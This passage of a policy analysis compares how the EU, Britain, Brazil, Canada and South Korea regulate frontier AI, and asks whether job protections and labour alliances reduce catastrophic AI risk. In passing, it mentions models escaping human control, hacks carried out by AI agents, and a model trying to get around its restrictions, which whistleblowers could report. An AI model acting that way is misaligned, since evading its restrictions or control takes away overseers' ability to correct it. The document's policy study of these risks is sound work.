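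In 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked the EU to fill that gap through the planned Quality Jobs Act. According to industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, the ETUC wanted workers to be able to challenge and overturn automated decisions, and unions to have access to the relevant data.

### One code, two fates

The Act sets out the duties of AI model providers in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the law. The final code of July 2025 has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

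Developers lobbied hard over the drafts of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper from early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the companies had weakened the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the group's finding that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the process.

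Even so, the safety chapter turned out stricter than the Act itself. Signatories must write a safety framework and assess the risk that a model will escape human control, carry out major cyberattacks or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The drafters thus restored part of what Parliament had lost in 2023.

Rights holders thought the drafters and the Commission were taking away what they had won. The copyright chapter asks signatories to respect machine-readable signals that keep crawlers off a website, not to bypass paywalls, and to give rights holders a way to complain. Creativity Works!'s *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025) accused the Commission of failing to respect the spirit or the substance of the Act.

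The coalition complained in more detail about the Commission's separate form for the training-data summary. Under the draft it saw, a developer would have to name only the top 10 percent of the internet domains it had used, and only datasets that made up more than 5 percent of the training data. Creativity Works! (2025) pointed out that a developer could avoid naming datasets by splitting them into smaller ones. A photographer with a small website would probably learn nothing from the list of domains. Creative organizations were still asking the Commission to reconsider after the final documents came out, according to Digital Watch's *Creative industries raise concerns over the EU AI Act*.

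At least one developer seems to have found the copyright rules harder to accept than the safety rules. Most of the leading companies signed the whole code and Meta refused all of it, but Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the copyright provisions. If the Commission had offered the code as a single document, xAI might have refused the safety rules too. Combining copyright and safety probably helped the safety duties when governments had to vote on a whole law, but separate chapters worked better once companies could choose what to sign.

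Creators have since pursued their copyright demands separately from the AI Act. In 2026 Parliament voted for separate proposals on copyright and generative AI. Voss, who led the work, said in the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector* that rights holders should be paid. That campaign does not depend on the Act's systemic-risk duties, so creators have less reason to defend those duties than they had in 2023.

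### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and many governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The resulting amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

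| Subject | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose and systemic-risk models | Duties since August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI used in hiring, dismissal and monitoring | Duties from August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to workers about high-risk systems | From August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Duties under the AI Act from August 2027 | Duties under machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
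| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Employers and providers must ensure a sufficient level | They must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Supervision of apps that developers build on their own models | AI Office role unclear | AI Office in sole charge, with some exceptions |

The amendment delays the requirement to notify workers by moving the starting date of the part of the Act that contains it, without changing the article itself. Employers can therefore use hiring or monitoring software for another 16 months without giving this notice, unless national law requires one. The ban on emotion recognition was already in force and remains so.

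The sharpest dispute was over machinery. The amendment removes AI in machines such as industrial robots from the Act's direct rules and tells the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law. In the Social Europe article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, ETUC leaders objected that workers could wait until August 2028 for protection. AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, has the same new deadline, so the date alone is a weak objection. The unions' better argument is that the Commission still has to write the machinery rules and could write them late or make them weaker.

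The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A system used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, the maker of software that sets a conveyor belt's speed to save electricity could call it an efficiency tool, while a union could point out that a sudden change of speed might injure a worker.

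Unions did save the duty of employers and providers to promote AI literacy among their staff in the position Parliament adopted. The Commission had wanted to move that responsibility to governments, and the ETUC welcomed Parliament's decision to keep it where it was.

### Who lobbied, and why the model duties survived

Pressure for the amendment came from well beyond the technology industry. In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE and 44 other associations, whose members include manufacturers, health-care firms and energy companies, asked for further changes, according to thedayaftergr's *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026). Machinery makers lobbied for simpler compliance. An analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, listed by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), traced parts of the wider package to the demands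 of large technology companies.

Unions led much of the opposition on workplace safety. IndustriAll Europe asked whether anyone had evidence that the existing rules overburdened machinery makers. On 6 May it sent *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's negotiators. Two days later the ETUC criticized a provisional agreement in a statement that the Estonian union confederation, EAKL, reposted as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). IndustriAll Europe concluded that workers' rights "become negotiable" when industrial lobbying intensifies.

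Worker protections fared worse than frontier duties, but union weakness is only part of the reason. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the new deadline of December 2027 also applies to AI in education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Legislators therefore did not single out workers. They could postpone the duties in all these areas before anyone had begun to comply. The duties on models, by contrast, had the advantage of already being in place. They had applied for almost a year, and most leading developers had signed a code explaining how to meet them.

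The high-risk rules and the systemic-risk duties also had different opponents. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers and employers, which have allies in every national government. The systemic-risk duties affect a handful of developers, most of them American. Mistral, the main European exception, had signed the code of practice.

The amendment may strengthen oversight of frontier developers in one respect. It makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the only supervisor of most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can inspect a company's premises, make its promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue. These powers concern the rules for applications. The AI Office enforces the duties on the underlying models through a separate system, but supervising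 applications will teach its officials more about the companies that build those models.

The office also takes over supervision of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. If its staff does not grow, that work could leave less time for checking models with systemic risk. The regulation requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

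Nothing suggests that negotiators gave up workplace rules to save the systemic-risk duties for AI models. The Commission's proposal left those duties unchanged, so unions had no opportunity to defend them or use them in bargaining.

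## National bills in Britain, Brazil, Canada and South Korea

Britain, Brazil, Canada and South Korea have all worked on national AI laws since 2022, but by December 2026 only South Korea had one in force that covers frontier models. Creative workers campaigned hard in Britain and Brazil. In Canada, unions and creators complained that the government had left them out. Both groups had little visible role in South Korea.

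### Britain's missing frontier bill

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government was more tentative in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, promising to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Jones (2026), *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The planned bill would have made companies submit their models for testing by what is now the government's AI Security Institute, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

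Ministers never introduced the bill. One of Computing's sources said a draft was ready before Christmas 2024, but another said there were still no hard proposals. In early 2025 the government postponed the bill to the summer, because it feared a backlash from the new Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Other decisions from those months suggest similar priorities. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* notes that an official action plan in January put innovation first, and that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a pledge at the Paris AI summit.

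The copyright dispute grew over the same winter. The government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Newspapers and creative organizations campaigned against this under the slogan "Make It Fair". Their allies in the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, then tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was about other uses of data. The amendment would have made developers tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them, but it would not have required any safety tests.

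The Lords kept sending the idea back after the Commons rejected it. On 22 May 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told members of Parliament that he regretted how the copyright consultation and the data bill had "collided", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). He conceded that the opt-out had not brought the two sides together, and promised a "comprehensive" law instead. The data bill became law on 19 June. Creators got only an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI, both due within nine months, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

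| Date | Frontier bill | Creators' copyright |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech promises legislation | — |
| Early 2025 | Put back to the summer | Consultation closes amid protests |
| May–June 2025 | Kyle promises a comprehensive AI law | Data bill passes without Kidron's amendment |
| July 2025 | Postponed to the next session | Waiting for the same law |
| December 2025 | Kyle's successor all but confirms there will be no bill | Official report still due |
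| May 2026 | Absent from the King's Speech | Absent from the King's Speech |

There is some evidence that work on copyright displaced work on the frontier bill. The same minister was responsible for both, and a dispute in Parliament over copyright took up much of his spring. After he promised a comprehensive law, what had been a short bill aimed at a handful of companies also had to settle an argument between those companies and the whole creative sector. By July 2025 the government had postponed the larger bill until a parliamentary session that would probably begin in May 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

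However, the first delay came before the fight in Parliament peaked, and the reasons reported at the time concerned Washington and investment. Passing the data bill did not revive the frontier bill either. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) lists the alternatives to an AI bill as existing online safety law, an amendment on child abuse material and the institute's continuing work. The King's Speech the following May contained 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One would let businesses test AI products under relaxed rules, so ministers had room for AI legislation but chose a different kind. The creators hadn't won a law of their own that could have replaced the frontier bill.

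Copyright probably lengthened the delay in 2025, while American pressure and the government's growth aims explain why it became permanent. This judgment would change if cabinet papers showed that the testing duty was ready that summer and that ministers held it back only because of copyright.

The government later used copyright as an excuse not to pass a frontier AI law, though the creators whom copyright protects had not asked it to. In autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that existing copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed works in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners,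 but usually not prosecution. A copyright rule about training in Britain also does nothing about a dangerous model that an American company trains in the United States and sells to British customers.

Britain's unions had focused on AI in the workplace. The Trades Union Congress, their main federation, published a draft AI bill in April 2024 that would have imposed duties on employers that use AI to make decisions about staff. The bill would not have replaced testing of frontier models, and the government adopted neither.

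### Britain's position in late 2026

A series of hacks by AI agents in September 2026 put rules for frontier AI back on the agenda. In October the British government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss of control over AI and require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen, and says detailed rules will follow.

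Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. The amendment is narrower than the 2024 promise because its reach depends on who uses the model, but it contains two provisions on frontier AI. The government drafted it within weeks of the hacks, which suggests that the government had enough parliamentary time before.

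Ministers still opposed a general duty. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if the law required independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

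Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that partly supports this fear. Developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law cannot have caused the 7 percent there. The EU's figure is only 4 percentage points higher, and EU privacy and competition rules may explain part of the difference. Reynolds's objection is reasonable for a small market, but these figures do not show that a testing duty would cut Britain off from new models.

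### Brazil's bill and its unequal bargains

One Brazilian bill, PL 2338/2023, contains articles on workers, payment rules for creators and duties for general-purpose models. Comparing its parts is more informative than comparing countries, because the same legislators decided on every part. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 from a draft by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

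| Subject | Who pressed for it | Who resisted | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Unions | Industry confederation | Officials write guidelines on job losses, training and collective bargaining |
| Creators | Musicians, authors, publishers | Technology companies | Developers disclose protected works, respect refusals and pay for commercial use |
| High-risk systems | Digital-rights groups | Industry confederation, technology companies | Impact assessments; social media recommendation systems left off the list |
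| General-purpose and generative models | Jurists, digital-rights groups | Technology companies | A risk assessment before release; more duties where risk is systemic |

Unions did worst in the final text, which mainly requires public authorities to develop guidelines. Earlier drafts had aimed for human supervision of automated dismissals and limits on mass layoffs without collective bargaining. An employer could replace half its staff with software without violating any of the guidelines. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), whose member companies employ the people the stronger articles would have protected, had campaigned for a lighter bill through 2024.

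Creators kept enforceable rights. A musician could forbid a developer to train on a song, or demand payment for its use. Fame helped them, because well-known singers could get meetings with the Senate's leaders and have the meetings filmed. They also faced different opponents from the unions. Most of CNI's members, such as steel manufacturers, don't train models on songs, so the payment rules cost them little. Publishers and record companies wanted to be paid too, so the creators had employers on their side, as authors in the EU did.

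Senators weakened some rules for high-risk uses but largely kept those for general-purpose models. The final version made the preliminary risk assessment an optional good practice for most developers but required it for makers of generative and general-purpose systems. If a model posed a systemic risk, its developer also had to document tests and the remaining risks. These duties mainly addressed harms to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, so they only partly match California's frontier provisions.

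The worker articles shrank while the model duties survived in the same text, which is evidence against the idea that a frontier duty needs strong unions. Creators' influence is harder to rule out, since they wanted the bill to pass and lobbied the senators who voted on it. But they did not need the risk assessments to get paid, and nothing in the Senate's changes suggests a trade between creators' pay and the assessments.

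In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that deputies were still working on their text, and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Seeking an agreement makes sense because the Senate, where the bill started, has the final say on any changes the deputies make. A month later Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to the Senado Federal's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

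The creators' success may have contributed to the delay, because it gave technology companies a costly clause to fight. Every month of delay also postpones the duties on general-purpose models. But the elections and the number of competing proposals explain the delay at least as well.

### Canada's bill that nobody quite wanted

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left officials to define that term later. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The government did not publish a draft for consultation before introducing the bill, and its later meetings were mostly with businesses.

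The Canadian Labour Congress, the main union federation, objected that workers had no voice in AIDA, a bill that would affect them at work. It also criticized the bill's focus on harm to individuals, which could leave out harm to a whole workforce. Performers', directors' and writers' organizations asked members of Parliament to require creators' consent and the disclosure of training data. The government had opened a separate consultation on copyright and generative AI in October 2023, which allowed it to tell creators that their main demand belonged there.

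François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, responded to some of the criticism that autumn by proposing amendments. They listed seven high-impact uses, starting with decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal, and added duties for general-purpose systems, such as assessing and reducing risks before release. He could therefore recognize workers' concerns without giving up rules for powerful models. Neither addition necessarily came from labor, since the EU was negotiating similar rules at the time.

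The Commons industry committee never voted on them. It began with the privacy part of the bill and stalled over a proposed tribunal. A separate dispute over government documents then paralyzed the Commons in the autumn of 2024. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament, which ended every unfinished government bill.

Complaints of exclusion probably made AIDA easier to delay. They added to a long list of criticisms, many critics wanted the government to withdraw the bill and start again, and no large group outside government was demanding its quick passage. But labor and creators had no power to suspend Parliament, and the committee's dispute over the tribunal was unrelated to their complaints. Putting AIDA in a separate bill would have helped it more than satisfying the unions. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the next government's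 AI minister, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation, so even a more popular bill might have struggled after the election.

### South Korea's law without a labor campaign

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after it impeached the president for declaring martial law. Parties that agreed on little else voted for it almost unanimously. The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines government support for the AI industry with duties on developers.

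Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report on their compliance to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California's SB 53, and added other criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million under SB 53. That is too little to matter much to a company that can afford such a training run, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines.

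Unions did not prominently support or oppose the computing threshold. They had more reason to care about the Act's other category, high-impact AI, which includes AI used in hiring. Civil-society groups complained that an employer using someone else's hiring software would usually count as a "user", so most duties would fall on the software's supplier. Unions could share that objection without having any view on frontier models.

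Korean unions can also resist automation through bargaining. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union warned that the company could not bring humanoid robots into its plants without labor's agreement. Workers whose union can bargain over robots need a national AI law less than American office workers do, most of whom have no union.

In 2024, the Korean Bar Association used its existing authority over lawyers to move to discipline a law firm over a free AI chatbot that answered legal questions. Newspapers and broadcasters wanted developers to disclose their training data, but the Act as passed does not require this. None of these groups is known to have tried to remove the Act's safety duties or to offer support for them in exchange for concessions.

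The Korean case shows that legislators can enact a frontier provision without an alliance with labor. It is less useful for judging whether such an alliance would strengthen the provision, because unions might have helped to raise the fines, or employers might have opposed a stricter law that the unions endorsed.

### Four cases side by side

| Country | Occupational groups | Their own demands | Frontier provision | Likeliest main cause |
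|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Creators strong, unions weaker | Copyright report, no new duties on developers | General testing bill dropped; narrower powers proposed in a cyber bill | US pressure and growth aims |
| Brazil | Creators strong, unions weak | Payment rules in Senate text; worker articles reduced to guidelines | Model duties in Senate text; waiting in the Chamber | Disagreement in Congress and the elections |
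| Canada | Both weak | Employment listed in proposed amendments | General-purpose duties proposed, never voted on | Deadlock and suspension of Parliament |
| South Korea | Little visible role in the frontier duties | No training-data disclosure | In force, with small fines | Agreement between parties on a light law |

South Korea is the only one of the four countries with a law in force, and it is also where occupational groups were least visible. This is weak evidence that such groups obstruct legislation, because even if they had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only law in force was in the country where they were least visible. Visibility is also a poor measure of lobbying. South Korea has no public register of lobbyists, so a professional association could have spent months talking to ministry officials without any public record of it.

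Timing would explain the results about as well. South Korea's assembly and Brazil's Senate both voted on their bills in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and his administration began pressing other countries to avoid AI rules. Britain had planned its bill for 2025. Canada's bill ran out of time in January 2025 for domestic reasons, but any replacement would have faced the same pressure.

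Brazil could still provide a better test, because deputies can change each part of the bill separately. If they drop the payment rules and the model duties then pass quickly, the creators' demands were probably delaying the bill. If technology companies still oppose the model duties after the payment rules are dropped, the creators' demands were not the main obstacle.

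## Whether job protection reduces catastrophic risk directly or through public support

Occupational rules could reduce catastrophic risk even if unions never influence a frontier AI bill. They might do so directly, by keeping people in charge of work that would otherwise pass to AI, or indirectly, if workers who fear for their jobs come to support strict rules for AI developers. The direct effect looks small for every rule except whistleblower protection. The indirect effect is plausible, but experiments so far haven't tested it properly.

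### Which rules address which dangers

AI could cause or worsen a catastrophe in at least two ways besides the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that SB 53 covers. A few people could use AI to take power, or keep it, because they would no longer need many other people to cooperate. Hospitals, power companies and other critical services could also come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody could take over when it failed.

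The table matches these dangers with five kinds of occupational rule and, for comparison, with whistleblower protection at AI developers. A tax on displacement would charge companies that replace workers with AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| Rule | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Dependence in critical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | None | Small: a reviewer may stop a harmful action | Small: an official can refuse to approve | Moderate, if reviewers stay in practice |
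| Reserved tasks | None | Small: fewer systems can act alone | Moderate: leaders still need people | Large: people keep doing the work |
| Layoff notice | None | None | Small: shows which companies replace staff | Small: shows where skills are disappearing |
| Limits on AI management | None | None | Moderate: harder to monitor and dismiss dissenters | Small |
| Tax on displacement | Small: slower investment | Small: slower investment | Small: spreads some of the gains | Small: slower replacement |
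| Whistleblower protection at developers | Moderate: staff can report skipped tests | Large: staff see problems first | Moderate: staff can report secret uses | Small |

Occupational rules do almost nothing to reduce the risk from weapons, because terrorists would ignore a requirement to get a licensed professional's approval. The rules could do more to prevent concentration of power. A president who wants to cancel an election needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse. If AI did their work, the president would no longer need their cooperation. But the laws passed so far mostly protect nurses, therapists, teachers and private employees, whose refusal would be less of an obstacle. A government that had already seized power could also repeal these laws.

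Job protection rules help most with dependence on AI, which experts consider one of the less severe risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for both severity and concern over the next five years, as did centralization of power. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the closest category to dependence, ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

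### How the rules could help

Suppose a faulty update makes a hospital's AI system recommend the wrong drug doses. Nurses who still calculate doses themselves can notice the errors and keep treating patients. If the hospital has replaced those nurses, it may have to close the ward. Reserving the task for nurses protects this skill better than requiring them to sign off on the AI's answers, because someone who approves hundreds of correct answers a day gets little practice working them out. Reviewers can also follow bad advice, as clinicians did in the study of biased diagnostic software that Bonta cited.

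Workers also need the authority to intervene. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes how Politico introduced AI reporting tools without the agreement of its journalists' union, and the tools made errors. The union forced the company into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. In this case an occupational protection led to the removal of a faulty AI system, though the system was far from catastrophic. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions.

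Job protection could also help by slowing adoption. If customers buy less AI, developers earn less, and they or their investors may spend less on the next model. Auditors and regulators would then have longer to prepare.

Layoff notices could also give officials information about what AI can do. A sudden wave of AI-related layoffs among programmers, for instance, would suggest that models could do much of the work of building newer models. This signal is slow, because the notice comes after an employer has adopted the software. It is also unreliable, because some companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs meant to please investors, according to Axios.

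### Why the direct effect is probably small

Most occupational rules apply to those who use AI, but the worst dangers may arise before a model has users. A developer can train a dangerous model and run it internally without employing a nurse or replacing a teacher. SB 947 does apply to developers, but only when they discipline or dismiss their own staff.

Protecting jobs in AI research would matter most for preventing loss of control. If models do most of the research, fewer people will understand what a company is building or be in a position to object. A law could require qualified people to design the safety tests for a new model and approve each large training run. This requirement would be both an occupational protection and a frontier provision, but none of the laws covered so far includes it.

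The public might accept such a rule. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which respondents opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing. However, there is no strong union to ask for such a rule, since unions represent only 4.4 percent of workers in computer occupations, according to Axios.

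Occupational rules could also hinder defense against cyberattacks. A security team might use AI to find and repair a flaw in a hospital's network within minutes. If the law required a person to approve each repair, an attacker who ignored such rules would have more time to exploit the flaw. SB 947 and the licensing laws don't cover software repairs, but a broad rule requiring human sign-off in critical infrastructure might.

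Finally, companies can shift their efforts to places or products that the law doesn't restrict. A company that cannot sell AI therapy in Illinois can sell it in another state, and a developer that loses legal customers can put more effort into programming tools. The shift to programming tools could increase the danger, since writing software is closer to cyberattacks and AI research than drafting a will is.

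### How much revenue could a restriction remove?

The argument from slower adoption depends on how much money is involved. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

Lost revenue = R × s × p × c

R is a developer's yearly revenue, s is the share that comes from the restricted professions, p is the fraction of that share earned in places with the restriction, and c is the fraction of those sales that the restriction ends. The company-research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. The table's other inputs are assumptions, and it treats law, medicine and mental health care as the restricted professions.

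| Scenario | s | p | c | Revenue lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off in some states | 10% | 30% | 10% | $0.24 billion | 0.3% |
| Reserved tasks in many states | 10% | 50% | 50% | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Near-total ban everywhere | 20% | 100% | 80% | $12.8 billion | 16% |

The share of revenue from these professions is the most uncertain input. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that coding was the largest use of Anthropic's Claude models in February, at 35 percent. All other uses together made up 65 percent, so an estimate of 20 percent for three professions is probably high. Shares of use also differ from shares of revenue, because some customers pay much more than others.

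Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that pace, the middle scenario would set the company back by about two weeks, and the near-total ban would cost it less in annual sales than it gained in those months. The delay would be longer if sales grew more slowly, but restricting a few professions would still do little to slow the company. OpenAI's annual rate was over $40 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so the middle scenario would cost it about $1 billion a year.

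The estimate could be too low, because a broad and credible tax on displacing workers might reduce investment in AI developers much more than it reduced their current revenue. Sacra lists Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion, almost 19 times its annual revenue, so investors are paying mostly for future sales. Many of those sales would presumably come from automating work that people do now. Even if investment fell, a developer short of money might cut its safety research before it cut the training of its next model.

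### The overlap between labor rights and frontier rules

Whistleblower protection avoids most of these weaknesses because it covers people who work inside the developer. An engineer may know that the company skipped a test for weapons knowledge, or that a model tried to get around its restrictions, months before any customer could. The protection doesn't slow useful applications of AI, and a developer can't escape it by selling to a different profession.

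Whistleblower protection is also an ordinary labor right, since it limits when an employer may punish a worker. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason. A whistleblower who loses her job has to show that her report was the cause. Union contracts usually require a good reason for dismissal and let the union challenge it before an arbitrator. General job security at an AI developer could therefore encourage employees to raise concerns that the whistleblower law doesn't cover, and SB 53's narrowed clause could exclude many.

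But unions are rare where this would help most, as the figure for computer occupations suggests. A union would probably do more to reduce catastrophic risk directly by organizing a few hundred researchers and contractors at frontier developers than by winning another sign-off rule for a much larger profession.

### Jobs worry people more than catastrophe does

Concern about jobs is widespread and growing. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. Fewer people expect to be affected themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March and found that 41 percent of those with jobs were worried about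 losing work or hours to AI.

Many people also believe AI poses catastrophic risks but give those risks little priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI among their top two.

Frontier rules are popular even without job protection. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred mandatory standards to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. The institute chose the wording, but the margins are too large for wording alone to explain.

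Personal exposure to job loss doesn't seem to explain this support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no differences between occupations in support for regulating AI. Its researchers infer that people in every kind of job share the concern about displacement. If so, an alliance with labor could add few supporters of frontier rules, but it could still persuade more existing supporters to care about the issue when they vote or call a legislator.

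### Do messages about jobs move people to act?

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk did worst.

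This is good evidence about what gets attention, but the test did not measure which policies people then wanted. Someone who responds to a warning about layoffs may want retraining or a job guarantee and have no opinion on outside audits. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two experiments on job loss itself had limited effects. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read either no statement or an invented political statement about automation and AI, which was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. The version that was pessimistic about jobs increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. All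 three versions slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, so fear of job loss cannot fully explain that increase. The optimistic and balanced versions made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign one, and about 3 percent did.

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that AI able to replace many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), these forecasts barely changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. AI agents were not yet common when the survey ran, so the same warnings might have more effect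 now.

A threat to a person's own occupation may affect their policy views more than a general forecast does. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their job. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers could still have taken "AI regulation" to mean rules about dismissals rather than dangerous models.

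### Does one worry crowd out another?

Researchers have more carefully tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as an existential threat, and others read about its immediate harms, its benefits or nothing. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and job loss. In one experiment, their readers rated the impact of those harms slightly lower, but this did not recur in a later, larger experiment.

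*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the study, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan admitting he was wrong to make the distraction argument. Narayanan thinks advocates of AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

Even if warnings about extinction do not reduce concern about jobs, warnings about jobs might still reduce concern about extinction. A reader's comment on the essay gives a possible reason. Halting the development of more powerful AI would also protect many jobs, but a law that protects jobs could leave the danger of extinction unchanged. Someone who thinks unemployment is the real problem might therefore be satisfied before the danger of extinction is addressed.

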